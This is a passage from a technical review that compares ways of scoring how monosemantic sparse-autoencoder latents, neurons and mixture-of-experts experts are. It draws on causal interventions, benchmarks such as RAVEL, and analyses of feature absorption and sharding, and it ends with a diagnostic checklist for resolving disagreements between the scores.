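The distinction matters for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to lower scores that AxBench's creators published earlier. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that it is suboptimal to choose latents only by how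 well their activations correlate with a behaviour.

Explanations of what activates a neuron can be equally poor at predicting its effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanations that OpenAI had generated for GPT-2 XL. In a sample of 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the explanations had an average coverage of 0.64 and an average purity of 0.50 (called precision and recall in the paper). They did worse on the causal test. If a group of neurons represents years, for example, then swapping in their activations from a prompt about 2000 should make the model complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2001.

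The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their explanation scores had somewhat more effect than randomly chosen neurons on numbers, but about the same effect on most tasks. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much larger effects on every task. So the activations carried information about the neurons' causal roles, but most of it was missing from the written explanations.

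Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observation alone can't establish whether a unit affects the model's output. Suppose two activations are always equal on natural inputs, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Recording more natural inputs can't reveal this, because the two activations are equal on all of them.

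In the researchers' example from a real model, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern across four models was similar. They predicted the effect of zeroing single latents in two ways, from the gradient (how fast the output changes as the activation changes) and from a linear probe fitted to observed activations. The gradient predicted the right direction of change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

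The probe did worse than a coin toss, partly because it used only the last token, while many of the latents fired only on earlier ones. For those latents, it predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer.

### Swapping attributes in RAVEL

The RAVEL benchmark makes the test for side effects explicit. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, use facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test whether some units represent a city's continent, they give the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replace those units' activations with the ones from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". With the same swap, the answer to "People in Paris speak" should still be "French". This gives three scores:

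- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the new city's value.
- Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the attributes.
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If the model answers every prompt correctly before the swap, the share of other answers that change is 1 − Iso. The difference score is then Cause + Iso − 1, and Disentangle equals (1 + difference)/2. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so its Disentangle score is 50%.

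These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B, on entities and prompt templates that the methods had not trained on:

| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% | 65.6% |

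The SAE latents did slightly worse than doing nothing would have. This is a poor result for SAEs, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the latents with a linear classifier, and a latent that helps a classifier recognise an attribute may not be one that the model uses. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction could also have changed some answers by itself. A better dictionary, or latents chosen by their effects, might do better.

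Some attributes may be hard to separate in the model. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. A unit that changes both attributes in such a pair might accurately reflect how the model stores them. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, includes the same kind of task for Gemma 2 2B, and swapping the whole activation again fails to separate the attributes.

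### An early attempt with causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by swapping in activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output shouldn't change. In an undated project report, *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, Brian Huang applied this test to the ten neurons in GPT-2 small whose activations correlated best with prepositions. He replaced each neuron's activation on a preposition with its activation on a preposition in a random text, and did the same for all other words. As a control, he swapped in activations from texts chosen without regard to prepositions.

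The effect on the model's loss was inconsistent, and the control swap lowered the loss for two of the neurons. For all ten neurons, the matched swap changed the model's whole distribution of predictions less than the control did, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This suggests measuring the whole distribution when a neuron affects many tokens slightly, but ten neurons and one concept are too few to validate a score.

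A unit can also fail the test despite having only one meaning. Unit A would fail even though it fires only on sport. It is silent on four-fifths of sport texts, so swapping in its activation from another sport text would usually turn a 1 into a 0.

### Strength and unusual states

A small change to a unit may have no visible effect, while a large one can make the model produce nonsense, as with the "primary" latent. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicts the effects of small changes almost exactly. When they scaled the change to each latent's largest recorded activation, the gradient still gave the right direction for nearly all latents. At five times that size, it was wrong by more than half for most latents. A causal score should therefore include several strengths, and comparisons between units are fairest at strengths that do equal damage to the target.

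Large changes can also put the model into states that no input produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about the unit's normal role. Zero is the usual value for a latent but may be very unusual for a neuron that is always active. This could be one reason why full masking raised perplexity by 11 to 24 for Gemma's neurons and by 2 to 16 for its SAEs. Swapping gives the unit a value that some input produces, although the rest of the model's activity may not match it.

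### Backup and small effects

If two units carry the same information, zeroing either one may change little because the other is enough. Two latents with different triggers but the same effect can also mask each other's role when both fire. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer as predicted, although changing whole layers of neurons did. In the first layer, the best-correlated 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. Redundancy would explain this, but so would a computation to which every neuron contributes a little. To distinguish the two, a researcher can zero units one at a time and then together. If zeroing either of two units alone lowers performance by 1 point but zeroing both lowers it by 20, the units were probably redundant.

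Single latents often have tiny effects. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zeroing one of the top 50 latents for GPT-2 raised the loss by an average of 0.013, or about 1.3% in perplexity, when latents aligned with the single direction along which the activations vary most were excluded. With those latents included, the average was 0.097. A typical latent presumably has an even smaller effect than the top 50.

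Averaging over inputs on which the unit is inactive makes its effect look even smaller. If a text's label depends only on activations within that text, zeroing Unit A can affect only the 50 sport texts on which it fires, so it can lower the sport score by at most 20 points. The actual drop of 6 points is equivalent to a drop of 30 points on those 50 texts. For Unit B, the same calculation gives a drop of 83 points on the football texts that activate it and 94 on the baking texts that do. By this measure, Unit B's weak response to baking matters at least as much as its strong response to football.

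Retraining the SAE can change the result by more than the effect under study. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries on one causal task. At one setting, dictionaries of the same size and sparsity recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the target effect. That spread was larger than the gap between the median dictionary and a much simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. A causal comparison based on one trained dictionary may therefore reflect that training run more than SAEs in general.

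## Scoring experts in mixture-of-experts models

The scores described so far apply to units that produce one number per input. An expert is a small network with its own neurons that outputs a vector, so a scorer must first decide what to treat as its activation. In OLMoE, an open language model used in several of the studies below, each layer has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, and the router selects eight experts for every token.

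### What counts as an expert's activation

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i computes, and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight, which is zero if the router doesn't select it. The scorer can use any of these as the activation:

- The routing decision (whether gᵢ is above zero) makes the score a description of which tokens the router sends to the expert.
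- The routing weight gᵢ also reflects how strongly the router prefers the expert.
- The size of the contribution, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, reflects how much the expert changes the model's activity.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, prefer the size of the contribution, because a selected expert may still output almost nothing. The choice can change the score substantially. Suppose an expert receives 90 punctuation tokens and 10 legal terms with equal routing weights, and its contribution has a size of 0.1 on each punctuation token and 2 on each legal term. Its purity for legal terms is 0.1 when tokens are weighted by routing decision or routing weight, but 0.69 when they are weighted by contribution size.

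None of the three shows what the expert does. An expert's output can point in different directions on different tokens, unlike an SAE latent, which always adds the same direction.

Routing decisions also limit how pure an expert can be. The average OLMoE expert fires on 12.5% of tokens, so a concept found in 1% of tokens can account for at most 8% of the tokens that expert fires on.

### Removing an expert and measuring the loss on each class

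An early causal score for experts comes from Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*. They designed a layer that stores its experts' weights in compressed form, which makes thousands of experts affordable, and tested it in image classifiers with 1,000 classes. To score an expert, they set its weights to zero and measure the share of accuracy lost on each class c:

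d_c = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The expert's class-level polysemanticity is the distance between this list of losses, d, and an ideal list, e, which has a 1 for the class with the largest loss and 0 for all others:

p = ‖d − e‖ = √((1 − d_max)² + sum of the other d_c²)

A score of 0 means that removing the expert destroys the model's accuracy on one class and affects nothing else. For the three invented units, take the accuracy drops assumed in the previous section and suppose that the model was 60% accurate on every topic:

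| Unit removed | Sport | Cooking | Politics | Science | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Removing Unit B damages two topics, but Unit B still gets the best score because its removal causes a much larger loss on sport than Unit A's does. The score combines the number of classes affected with the size of the effect, so values near 1 are ambiguous. An expert scores exactly 1 if its removal wipes out two classes, and almost 1 if its removal changes hardly anything.

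Oldfield and colleagues found that the average score fell steadily as they increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,024. This happened with two pretrained models, whether the layer was the last or second to last in the network. They conclude that experts become more specialised as their number increases.

Some of the fall could occur without experts becoming more specialised, because more of them share the work. If 32 experts divide 1,000 classes among themselves, each is responsible for about 31. An expert whose removal reduces accuracy on all 31 of its classes to zero scores √30, or about 5.5. If more experts then share the work, so that removing one lowers accuracy on the same 31 classes by only 10%, the score drops to 1.05. Only scores well below 1 imply that the loss is concentrated on one class. The researchers' charts for individual experts do show larger losses on fewer classes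 as the number of experts grows, but the charts leave out experts with small effects. The average also leaves out every expert whose removal changes no class's accuracy.

### Probes restricted to k neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models (ordinary models that use all their neurons on every token), using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and the form of the text. For each concept, the procedure was:

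1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. When testing an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
2. Rank the neurons by the difference between their mean activations on tokens with and without the concept, and keep the top k.
3. Train a linear classifier on those k neurons with 75% of the tokens, and compute its F1 on the rest.
4. Repeat this for every layer, or for every expert in every layer, and report the best result.

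They used values of k from 1 to 64. F1 should already be high at k = 1 if one neuron carries the concept, but should start low and rise with k if the concept is spread over many neurons.

Experts often had nearly perfect F1 at k = 1, where their lead over dense models was largest. They led in all four concept categories. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, outperformed a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Models that select a smaller share of their experts scored higher: Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, outscored Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

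However, the comparison favours experts in at least two ways. OLMoE's result is the best of 1,024 probes, one for each expert across its 16 layers, while the 7-billion-parameter dense model's result is the best of only 32. The experts' test sets are also small, which makes their scores noisy. An average OLMoE expert receives 625 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 156 for testing. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high unless the researcher chooses the winner on separate data.

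The router also sorts the tokens before they reach an expert. The original sample is balanced, but an expert's share of it need not be, and Herbst and colleagues describe no rebalancing. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert have the concept, a classifier that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.95, regardless of the neuron's activations. Picking the best expert for each concept will tend to favor such cases. Some of the high scores at k = 1 could therefore come from the router's sorting, and reporting the always-yes F1 for each expert would show how many.

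Even a sound result at k = 1 shows only that one neuron is enough to detect the concept. The neuron may also detect other concepts, as the hypothetical Unit C does.

### From neurons to whole experts

An expert made entirely of monosemantic neurons could still have as many meanings as it has neurons. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert a related family of inputs, but that claim needs its own evidence.

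Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, counted how many features each expert represented "monosemantically" in toy models, where they knew the true features. They trained 200 small models, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, to compress and reconstruct 100 artificial features. In 100 of the models the router started from random weights, and in the other 100 each expert started with a set of features assigned to it. This gave them 1,000 experts for each kind of start.

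| Features represented monosemantically | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly half the experts with a random start had no monosemantic features, although each had room for ten. A feature counts as monosemantic here if its direction barely overlaps with those of the expert's other features, even if it is spread over several neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore consider an expert with three such features more specialised than an expert with one, whereas the expert with three would rate as more polysemantic on most of the scores in earlier sections.

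Reducing each expert to a single neuron doesn't guarantee that it has only one meaning. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models in which every expert reads one direction and writes one direction, and called these experts "monosemantic by construction". But when they inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promotes most, they judged only about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

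### Two verdicts on the same experts

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert in selected layers of three models, based on 20 passages where the expert's contribution was largest. A judge then used the label to separate ten more such passages from ten that activated other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and the researchers conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts", which perform tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

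In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) scored routing decisions and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted its selection, then sorted written explanations of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all 20 in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over an average of 16.6. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

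Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, and its average F1 on OLMoE was only 0.305. Much of the drop from the original score comes from differences in the test. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, always answering "yes" scores 0.67, but only 15% of passages in the retest were positive, which lowers that baseline to 0.26. The retest also drew on everything the router sends to an expert, not just the passages where the expert contributes most, and its judge applied a stricter standard. Lasy and colleagues reached 0.60 with their own explanations, but these list several unrelated contexts for each expert, so the higher score isn't evidence that an expert has a single meaning.

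The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues searched, an average OLMoE expert is selected about 250,000 times, but each label is based on 20 passages. An expert could have one clear role where it contributes most and many minor roles elsewhere, much as a latent's strongest activations can be purer than its weak ones. On this evidence, the labels describe an expert's most prominent role, but not necessarily everything it does.

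Herbst and colleagues ran a causal check on 30 OLMoE experts, using prompts written to match each expert's label. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. However, only eight experts run on any token, so being in the top eight means little more than being selected. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was not selected 80% of the time, which is below the 87.5% expected by chance. The check is useful mainly because it shows that the router consistently selected the experts on matching prompts, far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance.

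### Syntax instead of topic

An expert with a grammatical role will look polysemantic when scored against a list of topics, just as style latents did against a list of objects. The cluster counts in *RouterInterp* may have the same weakness, since latents for "and" in recipes and "and" in contracts could easily end up in different clusters. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a layer with experts for weather and law as well as experts for possessives and superlatives, so a concept list for experts needs both topic and grammatical labels.

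Scoring an expert's inputs and outputs separately also helps. Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters. For the tokens an expert receives, and separately for the tokens it promotes, they measured how far the expert's distribution over the clusters differed from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expert's label | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
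|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives an almost average mix of tokens but promotes a very narrow set, so a score based on routing wouldn't reveal its role. The names expert shows the reverse pattern. The researchers take the higher scores with 5,000 clusters as evidence that experts do narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. This evidence is weak because splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower this kind of score. A broad specialist would usually score higher with 5,000 clusters too.

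### Token identity

An expert may also seem to specialise in a subject only because the router sends it certain words. Lasy and colleagues tested how well the current token alone predicts routing. In one layer of OLMoE, predictions from the token had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for predictions from SAE latents. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Token identity therefore explains much of the routing in OLMoE but considerably less in gpt-oss-20b.

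To show that context matters, Ternovtsii and Bilak gave their model the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and report that 86% of the experts differed. The model selects four experts at a time from 1,024, and in this case the two selections included seven distinct experts, only one of which was in both. At a later routing step, they shared two of six. The example shows that the same word can go to different experts, but it covers only one word in two contexts. Even one shared expert is far more than expected by chance, so the word probably still has some influence.

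Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They scored each neuron inside an expert by the size of its contribution, including the routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each of nine groups of text, such as code, mathematics and medicine. In six models, two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Tokens that occur in every group account for part of the overlap between groups. The gap between same-group and different-group overlap largely remained when the researchers used only those tokens, so differences in vocabulary can't explain most of it.

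The neurons specific to one group were concentrated in 13–23% of experts, but those experts also served other groups. This would explain why a neuron can look specialised while the expert containing it does not.

### Load balancing

Designers usually add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts, because the router may otherwise use only a few. The penalty can work against specialisation. If a training batch consists mostly of legal text, the router must still send some of it to every expert. A low score may therefore reflect how the model was trained more than any general property of experts. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* supports this, reporting that two kinds of router produced equally coherent experts when trained with the same balancing penalty and the same schedule for the number of active experts.

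Lasy and colleagues suggest that small batches make the problem worse because they contain few subjects. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OLMoE's experts covered about 11 clusters each even though its batches contained 4 million tokens, presumably on many subjects. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. The superposition hypothesis explains neurons with several meanings in the same way.

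## Units on which the scores disagree

The table below lists the scores for the three invented units and what each score measures. The last two rows use the damage assumed earlier for zeroing each unit.

| Question | Score | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the unit fires, how likely is its main topic? | Purity, four topics | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| How likely is its main subtopic? | Purity, eight subtopics | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
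| How many of the topic's texts does it catch? | Coverage | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| How well does one topic match its firing set? | F1 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.400 |
| How far does its average activation favour one topic? | Class selectivity index | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| How much does its activation reveal about the topic? | Separability, zeros counted, no one-concept rule | 0.230 | 0.323 | 1.000 |
| How alike are the texts that activate it? | MS | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
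| Do its strongest texts form separate groups? | VPS criterion, threshold 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| How well can a sentence predict its activation? | Correlation, best explanation | 0.397 | 0.645 | 1.000 |
| What share of the damage from zeroing it falls on sport? | Share on target | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| How much more does zeroing it harm sport than other topics? | Difference, in points | 6 | 15 | 0 |

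Unit A does best in four rows, Unit B in three and Unit C in four. Most of these results don't contradict one another. Unit A is the best choice for someone who needs to trust a unit when it fires, and Unit C for someone who wants to use a unit to identify the topic of every text. But some scores are meant to measure the same property, and disagreements between those are harder to justify.

### Two similarity scores for the same latents

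The two similarity scores, MS and TMS, mostly agreed in the 18 SAEs that Filus and Pokuciński trained on DINOv3. The correlation between them was above 0.75 in 16 of the SAEs and at least 0.50 in the other two. But the researchers also show two latents that the scores rank in opposite orders. One responds to islands and musical instruments and has a TMS of 0.12, while the other responds to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food and has a TMS of 0.05. Both have an MS of about 0.3, but the more mixed latent's MS is slightly higher.

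The two scores had a correlation of 0.87 in the SAE that contains these latents. If both scores were roughly normally distributed, about one pair of latents in six would still be in opposite orders on the two scores.

TMS is probably right about this pair. If images within a theme are alike and images from different themes are not, a latent with four equally common themes should have about half the average similarity of a latent with two, and 0.05 is a little under half of 0.12. However, the researchers identified the themes from only nine images per latent and chose the pair to illustrate a disagreement.

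Filus and Pokuciński mainly attribute the disagreement to the encoder that MS relies on, but the scores also differ in which images they count and how much weight each gets. They ran another test that helps separate these two causes, using the MS encoder to measure how much the embeddings varied among the images that TMS counts.

In all 36 SAEs trained on CLIP and BLIP2, TMS agreed more closely with this variance than with MS. For one CLIP SAE, its correlation was −0.81 with the variance (negative because similar images vary less) and 0.54 with MS. Much of the disagreement for these models therefore seems to come from how images are chosen and weighted, not from the encoder. TMS agreed more closely with the variance than with MS in only four of the 18 DINOv3 SAEs. The SAE with the two mixed latents was not among those four, so the cause of that reversal remains unclear.

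### A score chosen to match expectations

Alshami and colleagues compared five image classifiers that discover their own concepts. All five scored as highly polysemantic on CPE, the entropy of written descriptions, and CFM and MSAE, the two that use Matryoshka SAEs, were among the worst. This contradicted the results and user studies that the models' developers had published, so Alshami and colleagues proposed VPS, which counts visual clusters. CFM and MSAE scored best on VPS.

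Their explanation of what went wrong with CPE is only partly convincing. They point out that a phrase may cover things that look different, but this would lower the entropy and make a unit look more monosemantic. The dummy phrases explain the high values better, but they don't explain why CFM and MSAE did worse than the others.

It is reasonable to choose a score because it gives the expected result if the expectation rests on independent evidence. For example, people's judgments of the images are a good reason to distrust a score that contradicts them. The reasoning becomes circular if researchers then count the new score as further evidence for that result. Alshami and colleagues come close to this when they justify VPS partly by the models' expected behaviour, then use it to conclude that Matryoshka SAEs learn more monosemantic concepts.

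A score can also favour a model because both use similar methods. D-CBM, which doesn't use an SAE, had the second-lowest VPS on everyday photographs. D-CBM creates its concepts by clustering image regions, and VPS tests whether a concept's image regions form one cluster or several.

New human judgments can avoid this circularity. Alshami and colleagues collected some in a user study, in which VPS matched people's ratings better than CPE did. They divided the 60 concepts into three groups and showed participants highlighted image regions for each concept. Agreement between participants was 0.698 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

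The puzzling p-values for the two correlations might reflect different sample sizes. The VPS result (p = 0.023) is consistent with a sample of about 20, and the CPE result (p = 0.002) with a sample of about 300. If the groups were equal and each of the 45 participants rated one group, each group had 20 concepts and 15 participants, which gives 300 individual ratings. The researchers may have compared VPS with average ratings and CPE with individual ones. If this guess is right, the comparison favoured VPS, because averaging removes much of the noise in the ratings. With only 20 concepts, the true correlation for VPS could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The study supports VPS but doesn't establish that it is better than CPE.

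### Different inputs, similar effects

In one SAE for the language model Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the" and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of 192 texts, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times on the same token. Any score based on firing sets would treat them as unrelated units. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so they add much the same thing to the model's activity. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, where several latents with nearly the same direction fire in different contexts.

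Zhang and Wang compared the effects of the two latents on 18 short prompts, such as "Her stated", where neither latent fired at the last token. They added each latent's direction at that token, at the same strength, and measured the change in the logit of "aim" as the next word (the number that the model converts into a probability). The logit rose by an average of 0.56 for one latent and 0.61 for the other, compared with about 0.11 for two control latents. Across the 18 prompts, the changes for the two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.943.

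The evidence for a shared function is weaker than the cosine similarity of 0.943 makes it look. The figure covers only one word, which the researchers chose after an exploratory search, rather than the model's whole output. Two lists of mostly positive numbers also tend to have a high cosine similarity. The researchers added the directions in places where the latents don't normally fire, so the experiment shows that the latents can have similar effects, but not that the model uses them for the same purpose.

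Sharding doesn't make either latent polysemantic, but nobody can monitor or remove the shared concept through one latent alone. It can also make attributions misleading. Zhang and Wang imagine a colour direction shared by several latents, one of which fires only near gendered language. An explanation that credits this latent might seem to be about gender when the model was responding to colour.

Separate firing is not enough to identify sharding. Among pairs with a direction similarity of at least 0.7, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, but so did 80% of control pairs with dissimilar directions. Zhang and Wang had a language model examine the contexts of the similar pairs that fired separately. It consistently found two variants of one concept, such as a latent for "they" and another for "he" and "she", in only 16% of these pairs. For about half, it didn't have enough evidence to decide.

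### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often show feature splitting, where a concept is divided among several narrower latents, as with the base64 latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as the case where the narrow latents' firing sets barely overlap and together cover the broad firing set.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example of splitting in which one latent fired on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on those starting with uppercase "L". They detect splitting by training a classifier on a few latents and adding one more at a time. If the extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they treat it as part of the same concept. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the latents for the concept.

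Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general latent doesn't fire on some instances of its concept and a more specific latent fires instead. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", which activates latent 1085 instead.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether latent 1085 had also taken over the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction as latent 6510 did. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", zeroing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction.

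The penalty on activations explains why an SAE learns a single latent that combines two features. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. With one latent for each, both must fire at strength 1 on the word "short", for a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two can produce the same sum at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the same reconstruction.

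Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made a specific feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a general one, present on 25%. The general feature's latent stopped firing on that 5%. The latent's purity is still 1.0, but its coverage is only 0.8.

In real SAEs, absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. First-letter latents also tended to have higher purity and lower coverage in sparser SAEs. Ranking SAEs by purity alone therefore favours sparser ones and ignores the cases their latents miss.

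Low coverage alone doesn't prove absorption. Unit A's missed sport texts count as absorption only if another unit supplies the sport information on them. Otherwise, Unit A may represent something narrower than sport. Chanin and colleagues count a missed input as absorption only if a probe detects the concept there and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and probably underestimated it, because their measure excludes cases where the general latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, adds methods for detecting both.

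### Good explanations and weak steering

Scores for explanations and scores for steering agree only modestly. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models. For each SAE, they measured how well a judge could predict the latents' activity from explanations and how well the latents steered the model towards the described concepts. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs of SAEs were in the same order on both scores, compared with 50% by chance.

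Agreement between the two scores depended on sparsity. Their correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active latents, but slightly negative for those with about 520 or 820. The overall relationship disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions. These results compare SAEs, so they don't show how often the two scores disagree about an individual latent.

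*SharedSAE* (2026) used one dictionary for four language models. A single label fitted all four models for 88 of 90 latents, but the latents' causal effects agreed much less across models. Latents that detected particular tokens never steered the models. A label can therefore describe a latent's inputs accurately in every model even if the latent's effects differ between models or it has no effect.

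*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes "pointer-like" latents, which perform the same operation on different content. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word could promote "Paris" in one text and "seven" in another. Its effects would look unrelated to someone who compared only the promoted words, even though it did the same job in both texts.

Some latents have a similar problem on the input side. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found frequently active latents that follow the main idea of a text, whatever the topic. Such a latent would have low purity when scored against any list of topics, but it might still have one abstract function.

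### A diagnostic order

When two scores disagree about a unit, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work and change one thing at a time. A mistake in the threshold or labels could also invalidate the results of a later intervention.

1. Check the threshold. Calculate both scores on the same firing set, with the same weights, then score weak and strong activations separately. If the conflict disappears, the scores were describing different parts of the unit's activity.
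2. Check the labels. Read the inputs on which the unit and its label disagree, and try a coarser and a finer list. If coverage is low, look for a pattern in the missed inputs, such as the word "short".
3. Check the encoder. Repeat any similarity score with a second encoder, and correct for the average similarity of unrelated inputs. If the units change places, neither ranking is reliable by itself.
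4. Check the explanation length. Allow the explainer one concept, then two. A large improvement suggests a second meaning or a label that is too narrow. Then change the explainer and the judge, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices of this kind account for most of the variation in explanation scores.
5. Intervene. Zero the unit on inputs where it fires and compare the effect with that of similar control units. For suspected absorption, zero the other units that fire on the missed inputs. For suspected sharding, change the units separately and then together.

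The fourth check can make a large difference. On six SAEs, Zhang and Wang compared the ranking accuracy of the most dominant quarter of latents with that of the rest. The dominant latents had lower accuracy with every combination of two explainers and two judges, but the gap ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points.

Intervention comes last because it takes a lot of resources and needs a well-chosen target. The first three checks may resolve the conflict over the mixed image latents, but they can't confirm sharding or absorption, which depend on what the latents contribute to the model.

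### Errors and different questions

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes between criteria with different purposes, and this distinction works well for sharding and absorption. A latent can fire on a coherent set of inputs and still miss cases or share its effect with another latent, and all of these findings can be correct.

It works less well for the two conflicts over images. MS and TMS both estimate how similar a latent's inputs are, while CPE and VPS both estimate whether those inputs have several meanings. If the two scores in either pair still rank the same units differently after the checks, at least one of them probably measures its target badly.

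| Disagreement | Likely explanation | Error or different question? |
|---|---|---|
| High purity, low coverage | A narrower concept, or absorption | Different questions |
| High purity only for strong activations | Another meaning at weak activations | An error if the claim covers all activations |
| Low purity, high similarity | A missing label, or things that share a context | Usually an error in the labels or the similarity score |
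| High purity, low similarity | A concept that occurs in many contexts, or a label that is too broad | An error if the similarity score is taken as a count of meanings |
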